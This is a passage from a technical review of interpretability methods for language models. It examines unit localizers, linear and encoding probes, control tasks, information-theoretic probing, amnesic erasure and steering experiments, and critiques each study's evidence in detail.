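The small number of stories may also be a cause. With ten stories in each condition, about 1 per cent of units would have a t-statistic above 2.55 by chance, even if no unit responded differently to the two conditions. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,310, as many as the localizer keeps. The theory-of-mind selection could therefore contain many units selected by chance, and zeroing those would be much like zeroing a random set. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspected something similar after noticing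 that their theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers. The 200 sums should give a more stable selection.

Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli, with multiplication, logic puzzles and more varied stories. This would help more than adding stimuli of the same kind. The hard sums use three-digit numbers and the easy ones use one or two digits, so another thousand such sums would give greater confidence about which units respond to the number of digits. Both conditions also require addition or subtraction, so comparing them does not localize those operations.

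### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Better-matched conditions give a more stable selection of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a minimally different one that breaks a rule. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, the researchers computed a t-statistic for each unit, comparing the absolute values of its activations on the two kinds of sentence, and kept the top 1 per cent of units.

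They first split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and ran the localizer on both halves. The two selections shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Zeroing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where the localizer had found units that responded to the phenomena but had little effect on the model's judgements.

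The researchers then compared the units selected for different phenomena. Most selections had little in common, but pairs of phenomena that both involve subject–verb agreement shared 40 per cent of their units on average. Phenomena involving different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb agreement and the match between "herself" and the person it refers to, shared 15 to 23 per cent. Agreement phenomena shared only 6 to 8 per cent of their units with the rest of BLiMP. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models and that several of the linguists' other categories are not.

 

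One of their controls is a reason for caution about this conclusion. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. That is a little less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Part of what the agreement units share may be a response to any word that doesn't fit, whether the problem is grammar or meaning.

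To test the outlier objection another way, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer again on two halves of the data. They reasoned that if the localizer were picking up outliers, it would select the same units both times. The overlap was 1.03 per cent, almost exactly chance. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. Because the t-statistic doesn't depend on scale, random labels should give an outlier no advantage over any other unit, so the overlap would be near chance whether or not outliers respond to the real contrast. There is stronger evidence in the study's favour: replacing the selected units' activations with their average instead of zero also did more harm than doing the same to random units. In favour of the objection, one unit in Gemma-3-4B was in the top 1 per cent for 52 of the 67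 phenomena, and Gemma was also the model that ablation harmed most.

The pattern of overlap extended to other languages. Across 1,586 pairs of languages in Gemma, those with more similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared the most, at 72 per cent, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have many similar words, which could account for some of the overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues call their analyses primarily correlational. They showed that each phenomenon's units matter for that phenomenon, but left testing how much the shared units matter for agreement in general to future work.

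### Grouping features by activation profile

A t-statistic reduces a unit's behaviour to one number from one contrast. A researcher could instead record how each unit responds across many varied prompts and group units that respond alike. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) does this in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts rather than classifiers as its "probes", for features from a dictionary similar to those that sparse autoencoders learn.

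The method starts from one prompt, such as "The capital of Texas is", and the features that most influence the answer, "Austin". A language model proposes relevant concepts and writes new prompts that keep the syntax but vary the content. Birardi then records where each feature is most active in each prompt, and sorts the features by fixed rules. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80 per cent of the prompts counts as a detector for that word. A feature in a later layer that peaks mostly on function words such as "is" counts as promoting the next word, so it might belong to a group called "say Austin".

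This can separate features that a single contrast would group together. A feature for "Texas" and a feature that promotes "Austin" would both be more active on the Texas prompt than on a prompt with a sum, so a localizer would list them together. Their profiles differ because the first peaks on the name of the state and the second on "is". In Poldrack's terms, more varied prompts also give a better estimate of how often a feature is active when the supposed function is absent.

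Birardi compared these groups with groups based on geometric similarity. Features in the same profile group had more similar activation patterns (0.762 against 0.130) and peaked more consistently on the same tokens (0.425 against 0.183). But these scores measure much the same properties that Birardi used to form the profile groups, so they were bound to favour the method. The evidence also comes from only five prompts, and Birardi describes the validation as correlational and leaves ablations to future work. A tidy profile is a good basis for a hypothesis about how the model uses a feature, but it can't confirm that hypothesis.

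### Why prominent features need not matter more

Both approaches assume that what stands out in the activations is a reasonable guide to what matters for the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to output several features of an input, some easy to compute and others harder, so they knew in advance what each network had to compute. The networks learned to output both kinds accurately, but the easy features accounted for much more of the variation in their activations, as did features learned earlier.

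Two features can affect the output equally but produce different amounts of variance in the activations, because a feature's effect on the output depends on the weights that later layers apply to it as well as on the size of the activation. Suppose an easy feature changes one unit's activation by 10, and the next layer multiplies that unit by 0.1. A hard feature changes another unit's activation by 1, and the next layer multiplies it by 1. Each feature changes the output by 1, but if both are present equally often, the easy one produces 100 times as much variance in the activations.

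The t-statistic corrects for this as long as each feature has its own unit, since it doesn't depend on scale. It fails when a unit carries both. Take a unit whose activation rises by 10 when the easy feature is present and by 1 when the hard one is. A researcher looking for the hard feature compares 100 prompts that have it with 100 that don't, and the easy feature is present in half the prompts on each side. The difference in means is 1, but the easy feature creates a variance of about 25 in each condition, so

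$$t \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{25/100 + 25/100}} \approx 1.4.$$

A unit with a t-statistic that low is unlikely to rank in the top 1 per cent, even though it carries the feature the researcher wants. If the easy feature were more common in one prompt family, the unit could rank very highly because of that feature instead.

One way around the problem is to rank neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which takes the later weights into account. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in a preprint, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They scored each MLP neuron by the change in its activation between two matched prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. For each of 46 tasks, they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with the ones from the matched prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on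 other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The domains included formal and social reasoning, which are similar to the two abilities that Jamaa and colleagues had failed to separate by activation level. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the ranking method may not explain all of the difference in their results.

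## Decoding task information with probes

Ranking units one at a time can miss a feature that shows up only in a combination of units. Take the unit whose activation rises by 10 when an easy feature is present and by 1 when a hard one is. Suppose a second unit's activation also rises by 10 with the easy feature but doesn't change with the hard one. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves 1 when the hard feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe can learn combinations like this from labelled examples.

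### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at "cabinet" carry the number of the subject. She writes a few thousand agreement prompts, labels each one "singular" or "plural", and runs the model on them. For each prompt she saves $h$, the residual-stream vector at "cabinet" after a particular layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe turns the saved vector into a probability for each label:

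$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each label, and $b$ has one number for each label. The model uses much the same operation to turn its final vector into next-token probabilities. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to

$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

where $w$ is the "plural" row of $A$ minus the "singular" row, and $c$ is the difference between the two entries of $b$. The probe has therefore learned a single direction, $w$, and it sorts prompts by how far their activations lie along it.

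Training begins with arbitrary values for $A$ and $b$. The loss on each prompt is $-\log p(\text{correct label})$, which is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts $A$ and $b$ to lower the average loss, and the researcher stops when the loss on a second set of prompts no longer improves. She then measures accuracy on a third set that was not used in training.

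### Telling families apart and reading a variable

A probe can predict which family a prompt belongs to, such as arithmetic or factual recall. Quirke decodes labels of this kind at selected attention heads. High accuracy means very little without further controls. At the last token, "23 + 14 =" has an equals sign and "France, whose capital," has a comma, so the residual stream differs between the two before the first layer has run. A probe could therefore separate the families perfectly before the model has added or recalled anything. Surface words can also be enough to separate prompts, as when Noël's classifier distinguished "testing" from "deployment" prompts almost perfectly by counting words.

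A probe is more informative when it predicts a variable that changes within one family, such as whether the subject is "key" or "keys". At the subject itself, a probe can succeed just by identifying the token. At "cabinet", the token and its position are the same in both prompts, so the starting vectors are identical and no probe on them can do better than chance. If a probe succeeds there after layer 5, attention heads must have moved information about the subject to that position.

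The heads might still have copied something other than grammatical number, such as the identity of the noun. The probe could then have learned from its training data that "keys", "doors" and "lamps" have the same label. Testing the probe on nouns that weren't in its training data helps rule this out. In later layers, the probe might instead be detecting that the model is about to produce "are", a confound that minimal pairs don't remove.

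### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that memorises a tag for each word can appear to have found grammar in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe could do this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

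They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table compares a linear probe with two probes that have a hidden layer, which lets them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

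The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the largest one is also very good at learning arbitrary tags. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech, although this doesn't prove that the probe got that score by memorising.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so the probe may rely on it more there. If so, the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

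Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies the same design to part-of-speech tags. But the control does not isolate the probe's contribution as cleanly as Hewitt and Liang intended. If accuracy on random tags depended only on the probe, it would be the same whichever model supplied the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, for all three probing methods tested. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how easily word identity can be read from a model's activations, as well as how well the probe memorises.

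High selectivity doesn't remove confounds between prompt families either. A linear probe could distinguish addition prompts from capital-city prompts by the digits alone and still be very selective, because that one simple pattern is much easier to learn than a long list of random labels.

### Why an activation cannot hold more than its prompt

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. They also make a more fundamental argument about what a probe could possibly find. Let $T$ be the label, $S$ the prompt and $R$ the activation. The information that the activation provides about the label is

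$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. If half the subjects in our agreement prompts are plural, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. Reading the prompt removes all of it, so the prompt provides one bit.

The model computes the activation from the prompt, $R = f(S)$, and so

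$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

We could work out anything from the prompt that we could work out from the activation, by first running the model on the prompt. The activation can't provide more than one bit. It will usually provide the full bit, because two different prompts almost never produce the same vector, so an unlimited decoder could recover the prompt from the vector. This also holds at "cabinet" after the first attention layer, even if the model has random weights.

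On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the activation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information. They also doubt whether probing for this information makes sense, since the amount already follows from the theory.

Their own experiments illustrate the problem. They compared multilingual BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector everywhere. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, so BERT provided an extra 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse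 by 4.2 per cent. In theory it could never do worse, because BERT's vectors also determine which word is present. It did worse in practice because the information was harder to extract from BERT's vectors with a probe trained on limited data.

In practice, then, a probe measures how accessible the information is to that probe. Accessibility matters because the model is also limited in how it can use information. Before the first layer, the information that the subject is plural exists only at "keys", where the model can't use it to predict the next word. Moving it to "cabinet" adds nothing to what the prompt contained, but makes it available for that prediction. Attention heads and MLP blocks both begin by multiplying a vector by a matrix, so if a linear probe can read a variable, the next layer could also read it in a single step. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is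 a meaningful target, and call for better ways to define it.

One candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe, or one that needs many examples, makes the message longer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks and argues that it avoids the need to tune a probe until it is selective.

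The choice of score may matter more than the philosophical dispute. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity has very similar errors to Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with a baseline when both use the average loss. When selectivity used accuracy instead, the two criteria's rankings of probes were only weakly correlated, at between 0.09 and 0.16 in three languages. But the rankings from the accuracy and loss versions of selectivity were no more strongly correlated with each other.

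Comparing a probe with a baseline that doesn't use activations is a practical way to apply the information-theoretic argument. In the preprint *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode routes that a language model had not chosen in small environments described in words. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2.0 per cent of the time, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice did so 19.5 per cent of the time. Without the baseline, a probe score of 15 per cent might have looked like a modest success. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the other routes, since a different probe might have found one.

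### Decoding a property that was useless in training

Information can be accessible even when it is useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one model only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help the model tell one answer from another. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison models on the same amount of ordinary data.

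Then they froze each model and trained a probe to read the property from its sentence vectors, using new sentences in which the property did vary. The probe's training and test sets shared none of the relevant words, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their networks; chance is 50 per cent.

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained with the property held constant |
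|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The second column shows that the probe could read tense about as accurately when tense was no help in judging inferences. The probe's accuracy on the ordinary model therefore doesn't establish that the model used tense for that task, though someone who had probed only that model might have concluded that it did.

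Much of the tense information came from the network's initial word vectors, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent on the full training data. But even then, the probe did about equally well whether or not tense had been constant in training, at 63.1 and 63.8 per cent.

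The automatic rules that sorted sentences by tense and number matched the standard labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time, so some sentences with the other tense or number probably got through. The researchers also trained networks on an artificial task that avoids this weakness, which was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors retained less of this irrelevant information and did the task just as well.

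These were small networks, each trained for a single task. Some were recurrent, and others simply added up the vectors of the words in a sentence. A language model has to predict text of every kind, so tense and number help with some of its predictions. This makes the problem worse for comparisons of prompt families, because a model may compute a property even on prompts where it makes no difference. Ravichander and colleagues point to interventions as a better test of whether a model uses a property. Researchers can erase what a probe reads (amnesic probing) or push activations along the probe's direction (steering).

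### Grammaticality probes across 40 datasets

Testing a probe on different material from its training data can at least show that it has not latched on to one template. Li and Kim (2026), in the preprint *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this on a large scale with 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a mass-mean probe, which needs no optimiser:

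$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average activation on grammatical sentences and $\mu_0$ the average on ungrammatical ones. After the activations are centred, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn the task itself.

The researchers took 40 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used. They fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40, for 1,600 combinations per model. A combination counted as a success if the probe beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. When the probes read activations at the end of the sentence, the share of successes ranged from 7.8 per cent in Pythia-14M to 94.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The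 probes detected no signal beyond noise just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump".

A probe could count as successful across datasets with an accuracy of only about 55 per cent, and in five of the strongest models the successful English probes averaged 66.6 per cent. Probes were more accurate on datasets about the same grammatical phenomenon as their training data, but this may be only because the sentences in those datasets were more similar to the training sentences.

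Li and Kim therefore measured how similar the datasets were in sentence length, shared words and the model's activations. Accuracy was higher when the datasets were more similar, but it remained well above the shuffled-label level after they used a regression to remove the estimated contribution of similarity. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the probes transfer only between sentences that look alike. However, the regression adjusts for only these three measures, and the datasets could resemble each other in other ways.

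The models might also represent how likely a sentence is, and ungrammatical sentences tend to be unlikely. To separate likelihood from grammaticality, Li and Kim fitted probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model. But a sentence can be likely overall and still contain one surprising word, so the probes might be detecting a trace of that surprise. Li and Kim also found some overlap with plausibility, truth and similar properties. Probes fitted on grammaticality succeeded on 11.2 per cent of the datasets for those properties, compared with 55.9 per cent of the grammaticality datasets.

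The results support the claim that larger models have a direction that partly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many kinds of error. This is compatible with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that most phenomena have few top-ranked units in common, because a small shift spread over thousands of units could give two phenomena similar directions without putting the same units in the top 1 per cent for both. Neither result shows that the models use the shared direction when they choose between "is" and "are".

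### Predicting activations from features

Ordinary probes have trouble with correlated properties. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that predicts parts of speech accurately may be reading word identity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe starts with known features of the input, such as its words and grammar, and uses ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the model's activations. They measure its error as the share of variation in the activations that the features leave unexplained:

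$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

They then refit the regression without one set of features. Suppose all the features together leave 60 per cent of the variation unexplained, and removing the grammatical ones raises this to 64 per cent. The extra 4 points are what the grammatical features explain beyond the words and the other features. If the unexplained variation had stayed at 60 per cent, the grammatical features would have added nothing to the others, even if a probe could easily decode them.

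Ordinary probes and encoding probes can give very different impressions of the same activations. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer. Yet removing phonetic features from the encoding probe increased its error more than removing speaker identity did, so the higher decoding accuracy did not show that speaker identity dominated the activations. In a version of the model tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variation there.

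For text, Shen and colleagues studied BERT. Removing either word features or grammatical features increased the error, and removing word features increased it more. They conclude that BERT encodes grammatical information beyond what the words explain. Their choice of features makes this less certain. The grammatical features include the word's position and the sentence's length, which can both affect activations without any grammar. They also represented words by fastText vectors, from which a linear classifier predicted the part of speech correctly only 62.8 per cent of the time, so the part-of-speech labels may have supplied information about the words that the vectors lacked.

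A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers represent it. In wav2vec2, when the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words' measured contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its original size. They therefore advise caution in ranking different kinds of feature, and put more weight on comparing the same feature between models.

Even an accurate ranking would order features by variance, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's results give reason not to equate variance with importance. A feature that varies only slightly would contribute little to an encoding probe, even if the model's answer depended on it.

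## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model with just two internal numbers shows how a probe can read something that the model ignores. Its activation is the pair $(x, z)$ and its output is

$$y = 1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot z.$$

Let $x$ and $z$ each be 1 or −1, varying independently from prompt to prompt. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) reads $z$ perfectly. But replacing $z$ with zero leaves the output unchanged on every prompt, because the model multiplies $z$ by zero.

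Suppose a researcher happens to test only prompts in which $z$ equals $x$. The activation is then always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all classify these prompts perfectly, so she can't tell from accuracy whether her probe for $z$ is reading $z$, $x$ or both. If training starts from zero, the probe ends up giving both numbers equal weight. When she removes that combined direction from (1, 1), she is left with (0, 0), and the output falls from 1 to 0. She would conclude that the model uses $z$, although the output fell only because she also removed $x$.

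### Erasing a property step by step

Erasure is still a better test of use than accuracy, as long as it comes with controls. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a version for language models. Applied to the agreement prompts, it would start from the saved vectors at "cabinet", each labelled "singular" or "plural":

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label, which gives a direction $w$.
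2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. It may find a second direction that also predicts the label, so remove that one too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does hardly any better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors and measure how its predictions change.

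Steps 1 to 4 are known as iterative nullspace projection. Removing any direction might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Only damage beyond what the random removals cause counts as evidence that the model uses the property.

The experiments covered six properties in the final layer of BERT, whose vectors contain 768 numbers. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and the intact model got about 94 per cent of words right.

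| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
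| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasing the directions it read, though six properties are too few to rule one out. The probe for phrase starts beat its baseline by 26 percentage points, yet erasing its directions did not harm the model's performance. The probe for named entities beat its baseline by only 7 points, but erasing its directions lowered the model's accuracy by 9 points more than erasing random ones.

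They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words, but the evidence is weak. To erase the relations, they removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, the procedure called for removing 820 directions, more than the vector has. Accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent whether the directions were random or chosen to erase the relations, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses them.

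The results for parts of speech are much stronger, partly because the model made the kind of errors one would expect if it had lost that information. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent and hidden determiners (words such as "the") from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. General damage to the vectors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

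The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where erasing the information does the most harm. When the word was hidden from BERT, its part of speech was easy to decode only in the last layers, but erasing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12. When the word was visible, a probe could read its part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy in every layer, and the damage peaked at layer 11. A researcher who used probe accuracy to find where BERT relies on parts of speech would have missed layer 3 in the first case and had little basis for choosing a layer in the second.

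### Erasing too much or too little

A probe learns whatever helps to predict its labels, so erasing its directions can also remove features that merely correlate with the property. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by attaching a short vector encoding the correct label to each edited activation and training the output layer to use it. Accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent for the 12 parts of speech, above the intact model's, but to only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so in that case the erasure had removed more than the labels could replace.

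A full recovery doesn't prove that the original model used the erased property. Some of the recovery comes from the extra training, since adding labels and training the output layer raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure. Also, when $z$ always equals $x$ in the two-number model, the labels for $z$ are also labels for $x$, so an output layer trained on them would recover perfectly even though the original model never used $z$. The researcher needs prompts in which $x$ and $z$ differ, just as she needs prompts that separate digits from calculation.

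Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose a model stores a property in two units, each equal to 1 or −1, and the property is present when they match. Across the four possible pairs, neither unit alone predicts the property, and no weighted sum of the two separates the matching pairs from the others. A linear probe fails, so the procedure stops without removing the information about the property. An MLP block could still compare the units and use the result.

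In BERT, with the word visible, erasing parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers probably recovered the information from what the linear erasure left behind. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) state the general objection in their title, *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A large effect of erasure may come from a correlated feature, and a small one may mean that the model kept the property in another form.

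### Erasing a correctness signal

These difficulties matter for a recent preprint, *Convergence Without Understanding*. Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models share an internal signal of whether their answer will be correct, and whether they use it. They gave 14 models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each pair of models, they trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then tested the probe on the other model.

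The probes predicted whether the models' answers were correct with 66 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Usama and Chang then projected out the directions that best predicted correctness, which changed only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers. They call the correctness signal "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has almost no effect on the answer.

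The sample is far too small for that conclusion. The test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If every model took the test on all five, 1.5 per cent would be about one changed answer out of 70. When Usama and Chang accepted problems that at least ten of the models had solved, they had 224 problems, and the share of changed answers rose to 5.5 per cent. It ranged from 3 to 7 per cent across the eight models they tested.

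Even 5.5 per cent is hard to interpret, because the main text gives no figure for removing random directions. The correctness signal would hardly matter if random removal also changed 5 per cent of answers, but would have a small, real effect if random removal changed none. The test is also weakened by using problems that nearly every model gets right, which leave few wrong answers for the signal to distinguish from right ones. And the probes barely beat the baseline, so the erased directions may have contained only part of whatever signal exists.

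### Adding the probe's direction

The opposite experiment keeps the information and pushes the activation further along the probe's direction. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h + \lambda \hat{w},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. This is a form of steering, and Opiełka and colleagues' experiments with antonym vectors work in a similar way. For a probe that separates plural from singular subjects, a positive $\lambda$ should make "are" more likely, if the model uses the direction. In the two-number model, adding any amount to $z$ would do nothing.

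Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, a single-author preprint, tested this at different stages of training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. It uses four families of prompts, all built around controlled contrasts in the answer. For each combination, Xun trained a probe on the residual stream, added its direction at the same place, and measured the change in the logit of the correct answer minus the highest other logit. If $e$ is the average change, the reported score is

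$$z_e = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions of the same length. Scores between −2 and 2 count as no different from random.

The probes were nearly perfect from the start, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at step 1,000 in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one. Four of the other five effects pushed the model away from the correct answer, all in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth pushed the 12-billion-parameter model towards the correct answer at step 8,000, but it had disappeared by step 16,000. If the scores were normally distributed, about two of the 48 would appear significant by chance, so even these five effects may not mean much.

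The lack of an effect early in training is unsurprising because the model had not yet learned to use the information a probe could read to produce an answer. At step 1,000, the largest model's answer scores separated the two labels with an AUROC of only 0.524, close to chance. By the last checkpoint, its AUROC had reached 0.909, but steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect. This later result is better evidence of a gap between what a probe can read and what steering along its direction can change.

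### What a failed push leaves open

The pushes may have been too small to affect anything. The largest effect of any push of strength 1 in the study was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds between two tokens by less than 2 per cent. In the largest model, the median effect of a random push was 0.033 logits. Neither the probe's direction nor the random ones changed the answer much, so the experiment needed a positive control, such as a direction already known to change the answer. Without one, we can't tell whether the set-up would have detected a direction the model uses.

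A push of the same length is also a different test at different checkpoints. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun replies that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the range of strengths may have been too narrow.

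Second, the best direction for reading a feature may be the wrong direction for changing it. In the earlier example, two units both respond to an easy feature, but only the first also responds to a hard one. A probe can isolate the hard feature by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the hard feature appears, the activation changes by (1, 0). If the next layer adds the two units, the hard feature raises the output by 1. Steering along the probe's direction changes that output by 1 − 1 = 0, even though the model uses the feature.

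The model might also use a copy of the information at another layer or token position, which an edit at one site would leave untouched. Xun accepts that the result does not show that steering is impossible, and presents it as a test of whether a direction that works well for reading also works well for control. The simplicity of the edit is an advantage for that narrower question. A replication with two OLMo-2 models also supported the result, but only weakly under Xun's pre-registered rules.

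### Activations that no prompt produces

When steering does change the answer, the later layers clearly respond to the edited activation. They may never receive anything like it from a real prompt, though. Suppose we change the two-number model so that

$$y = x + \max(0, z - 5).$$

Real prompts still give $z$ a value of 1 or −1, and neither value affects the output. If a researcher adds 9 to $z$ when it is 1, the output rises by 5. She has found an effect that the model can produce but that never occurs when it processes a real prompt without this change.

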